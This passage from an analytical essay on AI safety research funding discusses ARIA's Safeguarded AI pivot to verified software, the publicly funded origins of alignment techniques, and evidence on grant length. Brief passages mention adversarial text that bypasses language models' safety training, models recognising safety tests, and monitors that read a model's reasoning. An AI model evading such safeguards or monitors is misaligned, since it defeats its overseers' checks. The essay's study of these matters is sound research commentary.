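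The extra money for tools is consistent with the model, even though a new mathematical foundation for software could take many years to produce benefits. A funder that expects AI to speed up research should keep supporting theory even when its timelines are short. ARIA designed its new tools for AI agents, so the tools should become more useful as the agents improve. Dalrymple also hopes that AI companies will use the tools to train their next models, which could bring benefits within a year or two. He calls this a win for both sides, although it might also help companies build more powerful AI sooner.

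The new thesis doesn't show how ARIA divided the extra £18 million between theory and software. If most of it went to software, the change did little to support slow research.

ARIA told the researchers already working on the tools that their contracts, funding and objectives would stay the same. New cybersecurity teams work to a much faster schedule, and ARIA now considers applications every quarter.

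### What else changed

Several other things changed at about the same time, any of which could have pushed ARIA towards the same portfolio.

- Fisher became chief executive. At DARPA she had led HACMS, which showed that formally verified software could withstand attack. Cybersecurity fits her experience well, although Dalrymple was already proposing the firewall while she was still waiting to take over.
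- Ammann became programme director. She had argued for verified software as a defence against cyberattacks when she answered the framework's critics, so the written thesis may owe as much to her existing interests as to new evidence.
- AI became better at attacking computer systems. That makes cybersecurity more valuable even if transformative AI is still far away.
- AI became better at proving theorems. Ammann reported that success rates on miniF2F, a set of formal mathematics problems, had risen from 26% to 63% in a year. This made verified software cheaper to produce, which is another reason to invest in it.

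Replacing insecure software with verified versions, which ARIA made its top priority, was already among the examples that Dalrymple and colleagues gave in 2024.

### Results and criticism so far

There is still little evidence on whether either version of the programme works. ARIA highlights one project, SAILS, which studies how AI could make pharmaceutical supply chains more reliable. Its team, led by the start-up HASH, interviewed more than 80 people in the industry, built mathematical models of supply chains and identified promising applications, which it is now working with companies to test. This is useful preparation, but it doesn't show that a gatekeeper can control a real supply chain safely. The new cybersecurity projects are too recent to have produced results.

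The harshest criticism came before the change of course, when a commenter on Ammann's post dismissed Guaranteed Safe AI as "vaporware". The commenter, apparently Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who had given a talk called "Formal Verification is Overrated", didn't believe that anyone could prove useful safety properties of complicated systems, and wanted to see a demonstration. Another commenter thought this was unfair, because the main paper was less than a year old and ARIA was already funding projects that would test the idea. ARIA has since cancelled the call for physical applications, which would probably have tested it most directly.

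Someone else argued that most of the agenda would be useless if timelines were short, because AI good enough to make it work would also be so capable that the agenda no longer mattered. He made an exception for software security, where AI could already help.

ARIA has therefore moved towards the part of the agenda that some sceptics find most believable. Hatfield-Dodds agreed that more secure software would be valuable and could be part of an AI safety agenda, but didn't think it was one by itself. A verified firewall might protect a water company from an AI-assisted attack without making the attacker's AI any safer. Other commenters saw a closer connection, because better security would also make it harder for a hostile government to steal an AI company's most powerful models.

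## Where alignment techniques came from

The verified software that ARIA wants to use against cyberattacks builds on research that the Australian and French governments funded in the 2000s. Other alignment techniques also draw on publicly funded science, some of it much older than alignment research. This history seems to be evidence for patient funding, because somebody had to pay for the early work long before anyone knew it would help make AI safe.

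The table traces five techniques back to nine earlier pieces of work. The gap is the number of years from each piece of work until alignment researchers took up the idea.

| Earlier work | Funder or host | Use in alignment | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry model, 1952 | Virginia Agricultural Experiment Station | Learning from preferences, 2017 | 65 years |
| Inverse reinforcement learning, 2000 | University of California, Berkeley | Learning from preferences, 2017 | 17 years |
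| TAMER, 2009 | NSF and DARPA | Learning from preferences, 2017 | 8 years |
| Sparse coding, 1996 | US National Institute of Mental Health | Sparse autoencoders, 2023 | 27 years |
| Interactive proofs, 1985 | Partly NSF | Debate, 2018 | 33 years |
| Singular learning theory, 1999 | Japanese government | Studies of how networks learn, 2023 | 24 years |
| CompCert, 2006 | French government | Safeguarded AI, 2024 | 18 years |
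| seL4, 2009 | Australian government | Safeguarded AI, 2024 | 15 years |
| HACMS, results in 2017 | DARPA | Safeguarded AI, 2024 | 7 years |

### Learning from preferences

The statistician Ralph Bradley worked on taste tests. People's senses tire when they taste many samples, so they find it easier to compare two at a time. In 1952, he and Milton Terry published a model that turns such comparisons into a ranking. Each item i has a "worth" wᵢ, and the probability that someone prefers item i to item j is wᵢ / (wᵢ + wⱼ).

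Bradley (1982), in *Paired Comparisons*, applies the model to a taste test of four versions of one product. He estimates a worth of 0.519 for the best version and 0.108 for the worst, so people comparing the two would be expected to choose the best 83% of the time. They chose it in 112 of 140 comparisons, or 80%.

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, used Bradley's formula to train AI systems. People watched pairs of video clips, each a second or two long, and chose the one in which a simulated robot or game player did better. A neural network learned to predict these choices by giving each clip a score. Where Bradley's formula has a product's worth, theirs has e raised to the power of the clip's score. On this scale, the best and worst products in the taste test would be about 1.6 points apart.

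The AI system then learned by trial and error to earn high scores. After 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour, a simulated robot could do backflips. Nobody had to write a formula for a good backflip, which would have been very difficult. OpenAI used a version of this method to train ChatGPT, which it released five years later. Companies still train chatbots on people's preferences.

The public money behind the 1952 model was probably meant for farming. *Some Statistical Methods in Taste Testing and Quality Evaluation* lists Bradley's affiliation as the Virginia Agricultural Experiment Station, and an example in the 1952 paper is about roast pork from pigs on different diets.

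Inverse reinforcement learning is a way of inferring what someone wants from what they do. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell published some of the first methods in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). Christiano and colleagues mention the approach mainly to explain why they needed a different one. Inverse reinforcement learning requires someone to demonstrate the task, and people can't easily demonstrate how to move a body very unlike their own.

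TAMER, developed by Brad Knox and Peter Stone at the University of Texas at Austin, is closer to the 2017 method. It let people train a computer player by pressing one key for good moves and another for bad ones. NSF supported the work through a graduate fellowship, and DARPA through a programme on machine learning. Nine people trained computer players for Tetris. By their third game, the players cleared about 66 lines on average, while most other methods had learned almost nothing. Some of those methods eventually cleared hundreds of thousands of lines, but only after thousands of games.

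Christiano and colleagues say their basic approach follows papers that a French group published in 2012 and 2014, and their way of asking for comparisons follows another paper from 2012. The gap between these closer predecessors and their own paper is three to five years, instead of 65.

The last step is also hard to classify. The 2017 paper acknowledges support from OpenAI and DeepMind, which makes it look like company research, but OpenAI was still a non-profit, and Open Philanthropy had promised it $30 million a few months earlier.

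### Sparse autoencoders

A single neuron in a language model often responds to several unrelated things, so its activity is hard to interpret. A sparse autoencoder represents the activity of many neurons as a combination of a few "features" from a list of thousands or millions. Ideally, each feature stands for one recognisable thing, such as a particular city or a mistake in code.

Part of this idea comes from neuroscience. In 1996, Bruno Olshausen and David Field at Cornell were trying to explain why cells in the brain's visual cortex respond to edges at particular angles. They looked for a set of small patterns φᵢ that could rebuild photographs of nature, using an amount aᵢ of each pattern. In one version, their method made this total as small as possible:

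‖image − Σ aᵢφᵢ‖² + β Σ |aᵢ|

The first term measures the error in the rebuilt image. The second penalises using many patterns at once, and β sets the size of the penalty. The resulting patterns looked much like the edges that the brain cells respond to. A sparse autoencoder minimises a very similar total, with a language model's internal activity in place of the image.

Anthropic and a separate group of researchers applied the method to language models in 2023. A more patient funder could not have eliminated most of the 27-year gap, because large language models did not exist for most of that time.

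In 2025, Anthropic used sparse autoencoders to study whether its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised safety tests. The same year, Google DeepMind's interpretability team cut back its work on sparse autoencoders, partly because a simpler method was better at detecting harmful requests. So this chain leads to a technique whose value is still disputed.

### Debate and singular learning theory

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate as a safety method at OpenAI in 2018. Debate builds on interactive proofs, which Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff described in 1985. They were interested in cryptography, where people often need to prove something to a party who doesn't trust them.

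ARIA cites a recent paper that Goldwasser co-wrote on AI models that prove their own answers correct. Debate remains mainly a research topic. Its origins aren't purely public either, since the result that two perfect debaters can settle any question in PSPACE builds partly on work at IBM in the 1970s.

Singular learning theory helps to explain why a neural network with millions of adjustable numbers can behave like a much simpler model. Sumio Watanabe, a mathematician at the Tokyo Institute of Technology, began publishing it in 1999. The theory gives each possible solution a learning coefficient λ, which measures its effective complexity. If a solution has an average error of L on n training examples, an idealised learner prefers the solution with the lowest value of

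nL + λ log n

Suppose solution A's average error is 0.01 lower than solution B's, but its learning coefficient is 10 higher. With 1,000 examples, A gains 10 points for accuracy and loses 69 for complexity, so learning favours B. With 10,000 examples, A gains 100 and loses 92, so learning favours A. A network might therefore switch quite suddenly from one solution to another as it receives more data.

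If real networks behave like this, the theory could help researchers predict when a model will develop dangerous behaviour. Nobody knows how closely ordinary training resembles the idealised learner. Timaeus, where some of Resolution's researchers used to work, began applying the theory to alignment in 2023.

### Formal verification: seL4, CompCert and HACMS

The origins of verified software are easier to trace because a funder described the earlier work that its decision depended on. DARPA's High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS) tried to build vehicles that hackers couldn't take over. Fisher, Launchbury and Richards (2017), in *The HACMS program*, write that two earlier systems were "crucial to DARPA's decision" to fund it because they showed that the programme had some chance of succeeding.

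The first was seL4, a microkernel (the small part of an operating system that needs full control of the computer). NICTA, a research centre funded by the Australian government, designed it and proved that its code does exactly what its specification requires. The code is about 10,000 lines long and the proof about 480,000. The team spent two person-years on the microkernel, eleven on the proof and nine more improving their tools.

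The second was CompCert, a compiler that translates programs into processor instructions. Xavier Leroy at INRIA, a French public research institute, proved that it preserves each program's meaning. CompCert took only three person-years, and Fisher and colleagues suggest this is partly because a compiler is easier to specify and divide into separate parts.

HACMS began with professional hackers testing ordinary vehicles. They had six weeks and full access to the source code, and found serious weaknesses in every one. They could take control of a small quadcopter in flight and crash its operator's computer.

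The researchers then had three phases of 18 months each to rebuild the software. After the first, the hackers had another six weeks with the quadcopter and failed to break in. In the second phase, the researchers used seL4 to separate the flight controls from an unverified camera application, then gave the hackers complete control of the part of the computer that ran the camera. Attacking from there during a flight, the hackers destroyed the camera application but could not affect the flight. The researchers also put verified software into a Boeing helicopter large enough to carry pilots, and the safety pilot noticed no difference in how it flew.

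These tests excluded physical attacks and assumed that the hardware worked correctly, so they don't show that formal verification works in general. Researchers in another study found mistakes in parts of CompCert that Leroy's proof didn't cover. Fisher also led HACMS herself, although the hackers were a separate team. ARIA still uses the test results as its main evidence that verified software can resist attack.

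DARPA could plan a four-and-a-half-year programme because Australia and France had already funded much of the slowest work. Progress elsewhere in computing also helped. Many verification tools rely on programs that decide whether a logical formula can be true. On the same computer, the best such program from 2011 solved 80 test problems about 25 times faster than the best one from 2002.

### Techniques that began in companies

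Adversarial examples are inputs that someone has altered to make an AI system fail. In 2013, Christian Szegedy of Google and colleagues at several companies and universities showed that changes too small for people to notice could make a neural network misidentify a picture. A year later, Google researchers published a well-known example in which a network classified a panda as a gibbon with near certainty. Developers now look for similar weaknesses in language models, often by searching automatically for text that bypasses their safety training.

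Monitoring a model's written reasoning also began largely in companies, and took less time to develop, about three years. In 2022, Google researchers popularised having models reason step by step, and by 2025 OpenAI was testing whether another model could read that reasoning to catch misbehaviour. No public grant funded either piece of work.

But even adversarial examples drew on or resembled publicly funded research. Academics were already studying how to fool spam filters in 2004, and a group at the University of Cagliari in Italy published attacks on simpler image classifiers in 2013. Szegedy and colleagues found their altered pictures with an optimisation method that academic mathematicians had developed decades earlier. Any technique in computing probably has a publicly funded precursor if traced back far enough.

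### What backward tracing leaves out

This kind of trace misses failures such as UCLA's DARPA-funded attempt in the 1970s to build a provably secure operating system. The team completed only a fraction of the proofs, and about three decades passed before seL4 achieved something similar.

In 2014, the US Office of Naval Research announced $7.5 million over five years for several universities to study how robots could tell right from wrong. This was long-term public funding for a question close to the centre of alignment, but none of the techniques traced here came from it. The work may still prove useful, but tracing today's techniques back to their origins would miss it.

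The trace also leaves out how much research each kind of funder supported. Suppose that in the 1990s, governments paid for 900 projects that might have helped with alignment and companies paid for 100. If 1% of each group succeeded, nine of the ten successes would be publicly funded, even though both kinds of funder were equally good at choosing projects. If governments had instead paid for 5,000 projects, the same nine successes would mean a lower success rate than the companies had.

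#### Would it have happened anyway?

Some of these ideas would almost certainly exist even without the grants that paid for them. According to Bradley, various people have discovered and rediscovered his model. The mathematician Ernst Zermelo proposed it in 1929 to rate chess players, and another researcher, Ford, proposed it independently in 1957. If the experiment station had never hired Bradley, AI researchers would probably have used the same formula under another name.

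*Deep TAMER* (Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues, 2017) provides similar evidence about the 2017 paper. It appeared three months later and combined human feedback with deep learning in a different way. Its team included Peter Stone and, according to Machine Design's *The Future of Robotic Feedback Deep Learning*, came from the US Army Research Laboratory and the University of Texas at Austin.

The two groups may well have influenced each other, and their methods differed, since Warnell and colleagues had people rate one player's behaviour instead of comparing two clips. Even so, if OpenAI and DeepMind had not done this work, a publicly funded group might have done something similar fairly soon. By the same reasoning, the companies could have managed without some of the public research.

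### Project Hindsight and TRACES

In the 1960s, two American agencies tried to measure how much science contributes to technology and reached opposite conclusions. The Department of Defense's Project Hindsight came first. It examined 20 weapons systems that had improved on an earlier model, such as the Minuteman 2 missile, which replaced the Minuteman 1 (IEEE Technology and Society Magazine, 2019).

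Teams of scientists and engineers looked for the research behind each improvement and found 710 "events". They classed 91% of these as technology and 9% as science. Only two events, or 0.3%, came from undirected science, meaning research with no practical goal. According to the National Academies, studies like this led to tighter controls on defence research.

The design of *Project Hindsight* obscured the role of older science. The teams counted only research done since the Second World War, a window of about 20 years, and left out anything the old and new systems had in common. If an old missile and its replacement relied on the same physics from the 1930s, that physics didn't count. Sherwin and Isenson report that only 10% of the innovations they studied existed when engineers designed the earlier system, but this is partly a result of what they chose to compare.

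NSF, which funds undirected science, responded by paying for a study called TRACES. Each agency's study favoured the kind of research that agency funded. TRACES followed five innovations, including the contraceptive pill and the video recorder, back about 50 years. Of the 341 events it identified, around 70% were undirected research, 20% research with a practical goal and 10% development. About nine-tenths of the undirected research was complete ten years before the innovation appeared, so a study that looked back only ten years would have missed most of it.

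The same thing happens with the nine ancestors of alignment techniques.

| How far back we look | Ancestors found | What the longer window adds |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 2 | TAMER and HACMS |
| 20 years | 5 | Inverse reinforcement learning, seL4 and CompCert |
| 30 years | 7 | Sparse coding and singular learning theory |
| 70 years | 9 | Interactive proofs and taste tests |

DARPA supported both ancestors in the ten-year window, so someone who looks back only that far will conclude that safety funders should copy it. A 20-year window adds Berkeley, INRIA and NICTA, but all the work is still in computer science. Neuroscience and the statistics of taste tests appear only in the longer windows.

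The window may not fully explain the disagreement about weapons, though. If Hindsight had just missed a large body of older research, we might expect it to find more events towards the far end of its 20 years. IEEE Technology and Society Magazine points out that Hindsight found far fewer there. The magazine also suggests that TRACES may have been right about the 1960s but would be wrong today, if engineers now depend less on new basic science.

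### A better test, from medicine

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by starting from the grants instead of the successes. In *Public R&D Investments and Private-Sector Patenting* (2019), Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues did this for the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which pays for much of the country's medical research.

NIH consists of separate institutes with their own budgets, so an application that narrowly wins funding from one might have missed out at another with the same reviewer score. Some research areas therefore receive more money than others for reasons unrelated to their promise, which creates a natural experiment. An extra $10 million for an area led to about 2.7 more patents by private companies. About half of the patents that built on NIH research were for a different disease from the one the grant was meant to address.

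This is much stronger evidence than any list of ancestors that public grants cause useful inventions, because it includes grants that led to nothing and compares areas that differed partly by luck. It also suggests that research often becomes useful somewhere its funder didn't expect, as Bradley's did.

However, drug companies have a strong commercial reason to search academic research for ideas, and patents are easy to count. An idea that makes AI safer may not make anyone money, so companies could easily overlook it.

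### What the gaps imply for funders

If new research took as long to become useful as the work in the first table, a funder's timelines would matter a great deal. Under the constant hazard from the earlier model, these are the chances that research with a given gap becomes useful before transformative AI arrives.

| Gap | Median of 3 years | Median of 10 years | Median of 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
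| 8 years, like TAMER | 16% | 57% | 83% |
| 15 years, like seL4 | 3% | 35% | 71% |
| 27 years, like sparse coding | 0.2% | 15% | 54% |
| 65 years, like the Bradley–Terry model | Almost 0 | 1% | 22% |

But most of a gap is often waiting time. Olshausen and Field's method worked in 1996, but there were not yet language models to apply it to. The seL4 proof took 11 person-years, but 15 calendar years passed between its publication and Safeguarded AI. Payoff lags for new projects could be much shorter than these gaps, because the language models that some of the older ideas needed now exist.

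For a funder with a 3-year median, the history is therefore more encouraging than the table. Such a funder can pay people to look for useful ideas in research that others funded long ago, as the Alignment Project did when it invited complexity theorists and economists to apply. This work may look like basic science on an award list, but it lets the funder avoid the long wait.

A funder with a 10-year median has time for projects like TAMER or HACMS, which adapt an existing idea to a new problem and test it. It could also support a few proofs on the scale of seL4, especially if the first results would be useful before the project was finished.

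At a 30-year median, even research like sparse coding has a better than even chance of becoming useful in time, but such research is hard to identify in advance. In 1952, no one looking for ways to control intelligent machines would have picked a study of roast pork. A patient funder could support many neighbouring sciences, but most of that money would go to work that never helps with AI safety. Public agencies already fund those sciences for other reasons, so a funder that cares only about AI might do better to leave that funding to them.

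Automated research would shorten work such as the seL4 proof, but it would remove only some of the waiting. AI systems could search old papers in unfamiliar fields for methods that alignment researchers have missed. Such a search might have connected sparse coding to language models sooner, but the connection couldn't have been tested before there were language models to study. AI systems also can't remove the time it takes to build hardware or the time a company takes to adopt a new method.

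## What studies of grant length in other sciences found

The best evidence from economists' studies of other sciences suggests that grant length alone changes researchers' behaviour only slightly. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), an American charity that supports biomedical scientists, has lengthened its grants from five years to seven and says that stable support lets researchers take more risk. If so, a funder that wants ambitious AI safety research has a reason to offer long grants whatever it believes about transformative AI.

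### Why a funder might tolerate early failure

The theory comes from *Motivating Innovation* (Manso, 2011), which considers someone working for two periods. In each period they can use a familiar method or try a new one that will probably fail but might be better.

Suppose the familiar method gives a researcher a 50% chance of a useful result each year. A new method has a 40% chance of being good. If it is good, it works 90% of the time, and if not, 10% of the time. The new method therefore gives her only a 42% chance of success in the first year. But if it works once, it is probably good, and her chance of a second success rises to 79%. If it fails, she can go back to the familiar method.

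| Plan | Chance of success in year 1 | Chance of success in year 2 | Expected results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use the familiar method twice | 50% | 50% | 1.00 |
| Try the new method, and keep it only if it works | 42% | 62% | 1.04 |

If she had only one year, she should use the familiar method. With three years, the advantage of trying the new method would grow from 0.04 results to 0.17, because she would have longer to use what she learned.

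Suppose a funder can see her results but not her method. The familiar method gives her a better chance of renewal if the funder requires a success in the first year, while the new method gives her a better chance if the funder judges her only on the second.

Manso's best contract for encouraging exploration is similar. It pays nothing for success in the first period alone and rewards later success, so someone who fails and then succeeds earns more than someone who succeeds and then fails. If the new method is especially likely to fail at first, the contract may pay for early failure, since failure is a sign that the person tried the new method.

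The funder also has to commit to the whole contract in advance. Getting the same result from a series of short contracts costs more and is sometimes impossible. Paying for early success encourages people to use the familiar method, while paying for early failure encourages them to do nothing.

Exploration depends on timely feedback, because people need to know when to abandon a bad idea. Manso therefore doesn't conclude that funders should leave researchers alone. The threat of losing funding discourages both idleness and risky methods, so a review that can end a project, like ARIA's after 12 months, could help or hinder exploration.

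Ederer and Manso tested the theory in a laboratory experiment in which people ran a simulated business. One group received a fixed wage and another a share of all the profits. A third received a share of only the second-half profits, so early failures did not reduce their pay. This third group explored more and was more likely to discover a better strategy. InformationWeek's *Pay-For-Performance Compensation Limits Innovation* reports that the fixed-wage group ended in the best location 60% of the time, compared with 40% for the group that shared all the profits. The experiment is good evidence about incentives, although the participants' careers did not depend on the result.

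The model has no deadline for a whole field, but we can add one to the example. Suppose transformative AI might arrive after the first year and make the second year's result worthless. The researcher should still try the new method unless the chance of that arrival is above one in three. A 3-year median timeline implies a 21% chance each year, so even a funder with that timeline would want her to explore. The funder would stop wanting this if its median were below about 1.7 years.

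### Howard Hughes investigators

*Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) looked for the same effect in real careers. It compared 73 biomedical scientists whom HHMI appointed in the mid-1990s with 393 others who had won prestigious early-career prizes and relied on NIH grants. HHMI funded people instead of specific projects, for five years at a time, and was forgiving at the first review. NIH had shorter review cycles, expected scientists to deliver what they had proposed and was less forgiving of failure.

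HHMI chose scientists who already looked exceptional, so simply comparing them with NIH-funded scientists would exaggerate the effect of HHMI's support. Azoulay and colleagues therefore gave more weight to the NIH scientists whose records most resembled those of the HHMI group. They also compared how each group's output changed over time, which removes the effect of any constant difference in ability.

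HHMI support led scientists to publish an estimated 39% more papers overall and 96% more papers among the most cited 1%. The HHMI scientists were also more likely to change the direction of their research. They had more failures too, publishing 35% more papers that were cited less than their own least-cited earlier work.

The 35% rise in failures is only modest evidence of greater risk-taking. A scientist who had simply become better at research should have fewer failures, but we would expect roughly this increase from someone who publishes 39% more papers. The share of papers that became major successes rose more clearly, by about 41%. Longer support could explain this, but so could HHMI's larger budgets, its looser rules or the prestige of the appointment, which might attract better students and more citations.

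The comparison can't separate these explanations, because every HHMI scientist received the whole package. HHMI's selectors may also have noticed promise that didn't yet show in the scientists' publications. If so, some of the difference would have appeared without HHMI's money.

Here a private charity was a more patient funder than a government agency, so biomedicine gives no reason to expect public funders to have longer horizons in AI safety.

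### A survey experiment on length and size

In *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, Myers and Tham (2023) isolated the effect of grant length by asking professors about hypothetical grants. They emailed 131,672 professors at about 150 American universities and used the answers of 4,175 who did research. Each professor read about a grant with a random size between $100,000 and $2 million and a random length between two and ten years, then chose from a list of five the two most important changes the grant would let them make.

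The table converts Myers and Tham's estimates into the effect of doubling a grant's length or size, in percentage points.

| Change to the research | Professors choosing it | Effect of twice the length | Effect of twice the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expand current projects | 61% | +1.2 | +1.8 |
| Take on riskier projects | 53% | +0.8 | +1.2 |
| Work faster | 36% | −3.9 | −1.7 |
| Move in new directions | 33% | +0.6 | −1.1 |
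| Be more accurate | 17% | +1.2 | −0.2 |

Myers and Tham tested ten effects, and only three were statistically reliable after they corrected for multiple comparisons. Longer grants and larger grants each made professors less concerned with speed, and larger grants also made them more likely to expand their existing work.

Longer grants made tenured professors more willing to take risks. Doubling a grant's length had an effect about 7 points greater on them than on untenured professors. An untenured professor who comes up for tenure in three years may have little use for a six-year grant, so long grants and job security seem to work best together.

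These effects are still small for such a large change in length. Funders more often consider changes of 15% to 30% in a grant's length or size, which Myers and Tham estimate would alter the choice of strategy by only 1 or 2 points.

#### Money or time?

Myers and Tham also asked the professors to compare two grants. They described a grant of a given size lasting two to five years, then asked how large a grant lasting six to ten years would have to be to seem equally good. On average, professors would give up about $57,000, or 7% of the grant, for an extra year. Excluding the tenth of the sample most willing to give up money lowers the estimate to about $34,000.

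Myers and Tham summarise these preferences with a formula in which the value of a grant is proportional to

A^0.77 × D^0.23

where A is the total amount and D is the number of years. By this formula, $810,000 over six years is as good as $1 million over three. Doubling the length is therefore worth about as much to the average professor as adding 23% to the money.

Professors may care little about the length of any single grant because they expect to win others. Those in the survey expected to raise $549,000 on average over the next five years, on top of $431,000 already guaranteed. As Myers and Tham predicted, professors who could easily find other funding had a stronger preference for money.

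NIH offered scientists a similar exchange in 2015, when it introduced awards that lasted about 30% longer than its usual grants but provided 10% to 20% less in total. By Myers and Tham's formula, the average professor would accept a cut of only about 8% for that much extra time. Some scientists were happy with the exchange, while others feared that laboratories would have to lay people off. NIH also promised more flexibility and less paperwork, so those who accepted may not have done so for the extra time alone.

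#### How much can we trust the answers?

Only 3.3% of the professors Myers and Tham contacted completed the survey. Myers and Tham randomly varied the reminders and rewards they offered, which let them estimate whether reluctant respondents had different preferences. They found little sign of a difference. Where universities publish salaries, most professors reported salaries close to the published ones.

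A more serious problem is that the professors had nothing at stake. Someone who says a ten-year grant would make them bolder might still spend it on the work they already know. The effect could also be larger than the professors predicted, because people may not foresee the ideas they would have after several secure years.

The effects of grant length are hard to study using real grants. Grants longer than six years are very rare, and longer grants are usually larger, by about $500,000 on average for each additional year. A simple comparison of long and short grants would therefore also compare large grants with small ones.

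### Renewal, tenure and other recent evidence

Researchers may avoid risk because they expect it to reduce their chances of getting their next grant. *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?* (Azoulay and Greenblatt, 2025) examined renewals of more than 100,000 standard NIH grants. It used four measures of risk, including whether scientists had moved away from their earlier work and whether the results were extreme successes or failures. NIH renewed the riskier grants at markedly lower rates by all four measures. The penalty was larger for new investigators.

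This penalty would compound for anyone who relies on short grants. In the earlier example of an eight-year project on two-year grants, lowering the chance of each renewal from 90% to 75% cut the chance of finishing from 73% to 42%. A funder that offers short grants should therefore be especially careful about how it treats failure at renewal.

NIH's small exploratory grants are supposed to encourage risk, but Paula Stephan and Chiara Franzoni, writing for Brookings (2023), doubt that they are large or long enough to do so. Stephan and Franzoni write that scientists often use these grants to prepare an application for a standard grant, which gives them a strong incentive to publish something quickly.

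Studies of job security have mixed results. *Tenure and Research Trajectories* (2024) reports that after tenure, professors' work becomes more novel and less likely to be highly cited, as we would expect if they took more risks. The change is gradual, though, and tenure may not be its cause.

*The geography of novel and atypical research* (2025), by Veugelers and colleagues, found that early-career scientists who won European Research Council grants were more likely to do risky research than unsuccessful applicants. It found no such effect among advanced researchers. This seems to contradict Myers and Tham's finding about tenure, but Myers and Tham compared long grants with short ones, while Veugelers and colleagues compared having a grant with not having one. A young scientist may need a grant to try anything risky, and then gain little from extra years of funding if a tenure decision is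 approaching.

Other recent work is about how funders choose projects or arrange payments. Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader, in *Choose Your Moments*, found that scientists typically prefer to fund projects that divide reviewers. They estimate that taking this preference into account would change about 10% of NIH's marginal decisions. Carnehl, Ottaviani and Preusser (2024), in *Designing Scientific Grants*, favour paying grants in stages, but say that economists have done too little research on how the stages affect one another. This gap is significant for AI safety because ARIA and Schmidt Sciences both make later funding depend on progress.

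### What carries over to AI safety

Longer grants made professors less concerned with working fast, whether or not they had tenure. This is probably the most useful finding for AI safety funders. A funder with a 30-year median timeline could ignore it, but one with a 3-year median has a small reason to keep grants short, even if it likes ambitious research.

The finding about risk is harder to apply, because many AI safety researchers work at non-profits where nobody has tenure. A long grant might make little difference to them, as it did to untenured professors, or it might matter more, because the grant is their job security and they have few other funders. Myers and Tham surveyed only university professors, so we can't tell which from their results. The results apply more directly to the senior academics whom AISI recruited from economics and mathematics.

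Citations are also a poor measure of success in AI safety. A paper on a new way to detect deception could be widely cited even if no developer used the method. A small improvement to a company's monitoring might prevent serious harm and never appear in a journal. So even if HHMI's methods doubled the number of highly cited AI safety papers, we wouldn't know how much safer they had made AI.

More importantly, none of these studies compared researchers who held different beliefs about a deadline for their whole field. The HHMI scientists could expect biology to need new ideas for the rest of their careers, so a failure in 1996 could lead to a success in 2006. An AI safety researcher with short timelines may not expect to have ten years. A funder can learn something from these studies about how to get bolder research, but not whether bold research is the best use of the time left.

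#### Who applies

Myers and Tham think a grant's design probably affects who applies more than how the winners work. For example, if a funder makes 50 grants and longer terms raise the share of risky projects among the same researchers by 2 percentage points, that adds one risky project. If longer terms also attracted theorists who would not otherwise have applied, and this raised the share of risky projects from 30% to 50%, the funder would gain ten.

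These numbers are invented, but some applicants to AISI did worry that they couldn't hire anyone in time, and others with the same worry may never have applied. Short grants could therefore leave a funder with a cautious portfolio by discouraging people whose ideas take longer, even if its staff would have liked to fund them.

AI safety funders make too few grants to measure how grant length affects researchers' behaviour. If AISI had given a random half of its 60 projects an extra year, the share of projects taking risks would have had to differ by about 25 percentage points between the two halves to be distinguishable from chance. Reliably detecting a difference of 2 points would take roughly 10,000 projects in each half. Funders could more easily learn how grant length affects who applies, by advertising the same call with different grant lengths to different universities.

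## Why the comparison does not isolate timeline beliefs

Timeline beliefs are harder for economists to study than grant length, which appears in every grant letter. Few funders publish their beliefs about timelines, and funders with different beliefs usually differ in many other ways too.

### The causal question

The effect of a funder's timeline belief is the difference between its actual portfolio and the one it would have if only that belief changed. Suppose Coefficient Giving puts 40% of its research money into slow projects, and would put in 60% if its median timeline were 15 years instead of 3. The effect of the belief is then 20 percentage points. But nobody can observe the 60%, because Coefficient Giving only makes grants under the timeline belief it actually holds.

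The usual substitute is a different funder. If a public agency with a 15-year median puts 45% of its money into slow projects, the difference between the two breaks down like this:

(45 − 40) = (60 − 40) + (45 − 60)

The left side is the 5-point difference that an outsider sees. The first term on the right is the 20-point effect of the belief. The second, minus 15 points, is the combined effect of all the other differences between the agency and Coefficient Giving. If those differences had added 15 points instead, the outsider would have seen a gap of 35 points. So the size of the gap alone doesn't show how much beliefs matter.

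It is also hard to say what "nothing else" should include. A funder that comes to expect transformative AI soon may hire people who know language models well and who may prefer quick experiments. In that case, their influence is part of the effect of the belief. But if the funder hired them for other reasons and they brought their short timelines with them, the hiring is a confounder, even though the list of awards would look the same.

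The confounders below can bias the comparison in either direction. If non-EA funders do have longer timelines, a confounder that makes their portfolios look slower exaggerates the effect of those timelines, and one that makes their portfolios look quicker hides it.

### What the funder is for

NSF has a legal mission to promote science and the nation's health, prosperity and defence. Its reviewers must judge every proposal on its benefits to society as well as its contribution to knowledge, and those benefits include better science education and a larger technical workforce. A project that trains doctoral students therefore has an advantage unrelated to AI timelines. Because training students is slow, comparing NSF with effective-altruist funders exaggerates the effect of timeline beliefs on what they fund.

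A national-security purpose can have the opposite effect. In one of AI Forge's challenges, DARPA asks for better sandboxes, which are closed environments that limit what an AI agent can do. DARPA wants the sandboxes to prevent leaks when an agent works with information at several levels of secrecy. An EA funder would have little reason to pay for that, whatever timelines it believed in.

GovSignals lists 13 government sponsors for AI Forge, 11 of which are military or intelligence bodies. DARPA also hopes the research will help companies and federal agencies adopt AI sooner. These aims favour work that is nearly ready to use, which would hide any effect of long timelines.

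Even so, military funders don't always want quick results. ExecutiveGov's *DOW Picks 20 University Teams for $150M MURI Awards* describes a much slower programme in the same department. The programme has supported basic research since 1985, and its latest awards average $7.5 million over five years. The department would seem impatient or patient depending on whether one looked only at AI Forge or only at these awards.

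### Who may apply

Only US universities and military academies can lead an AI Forge project. Independent non-profits such as Redwood Research and FAR.AI could at most join a university's team, and national laboratories can't take part.

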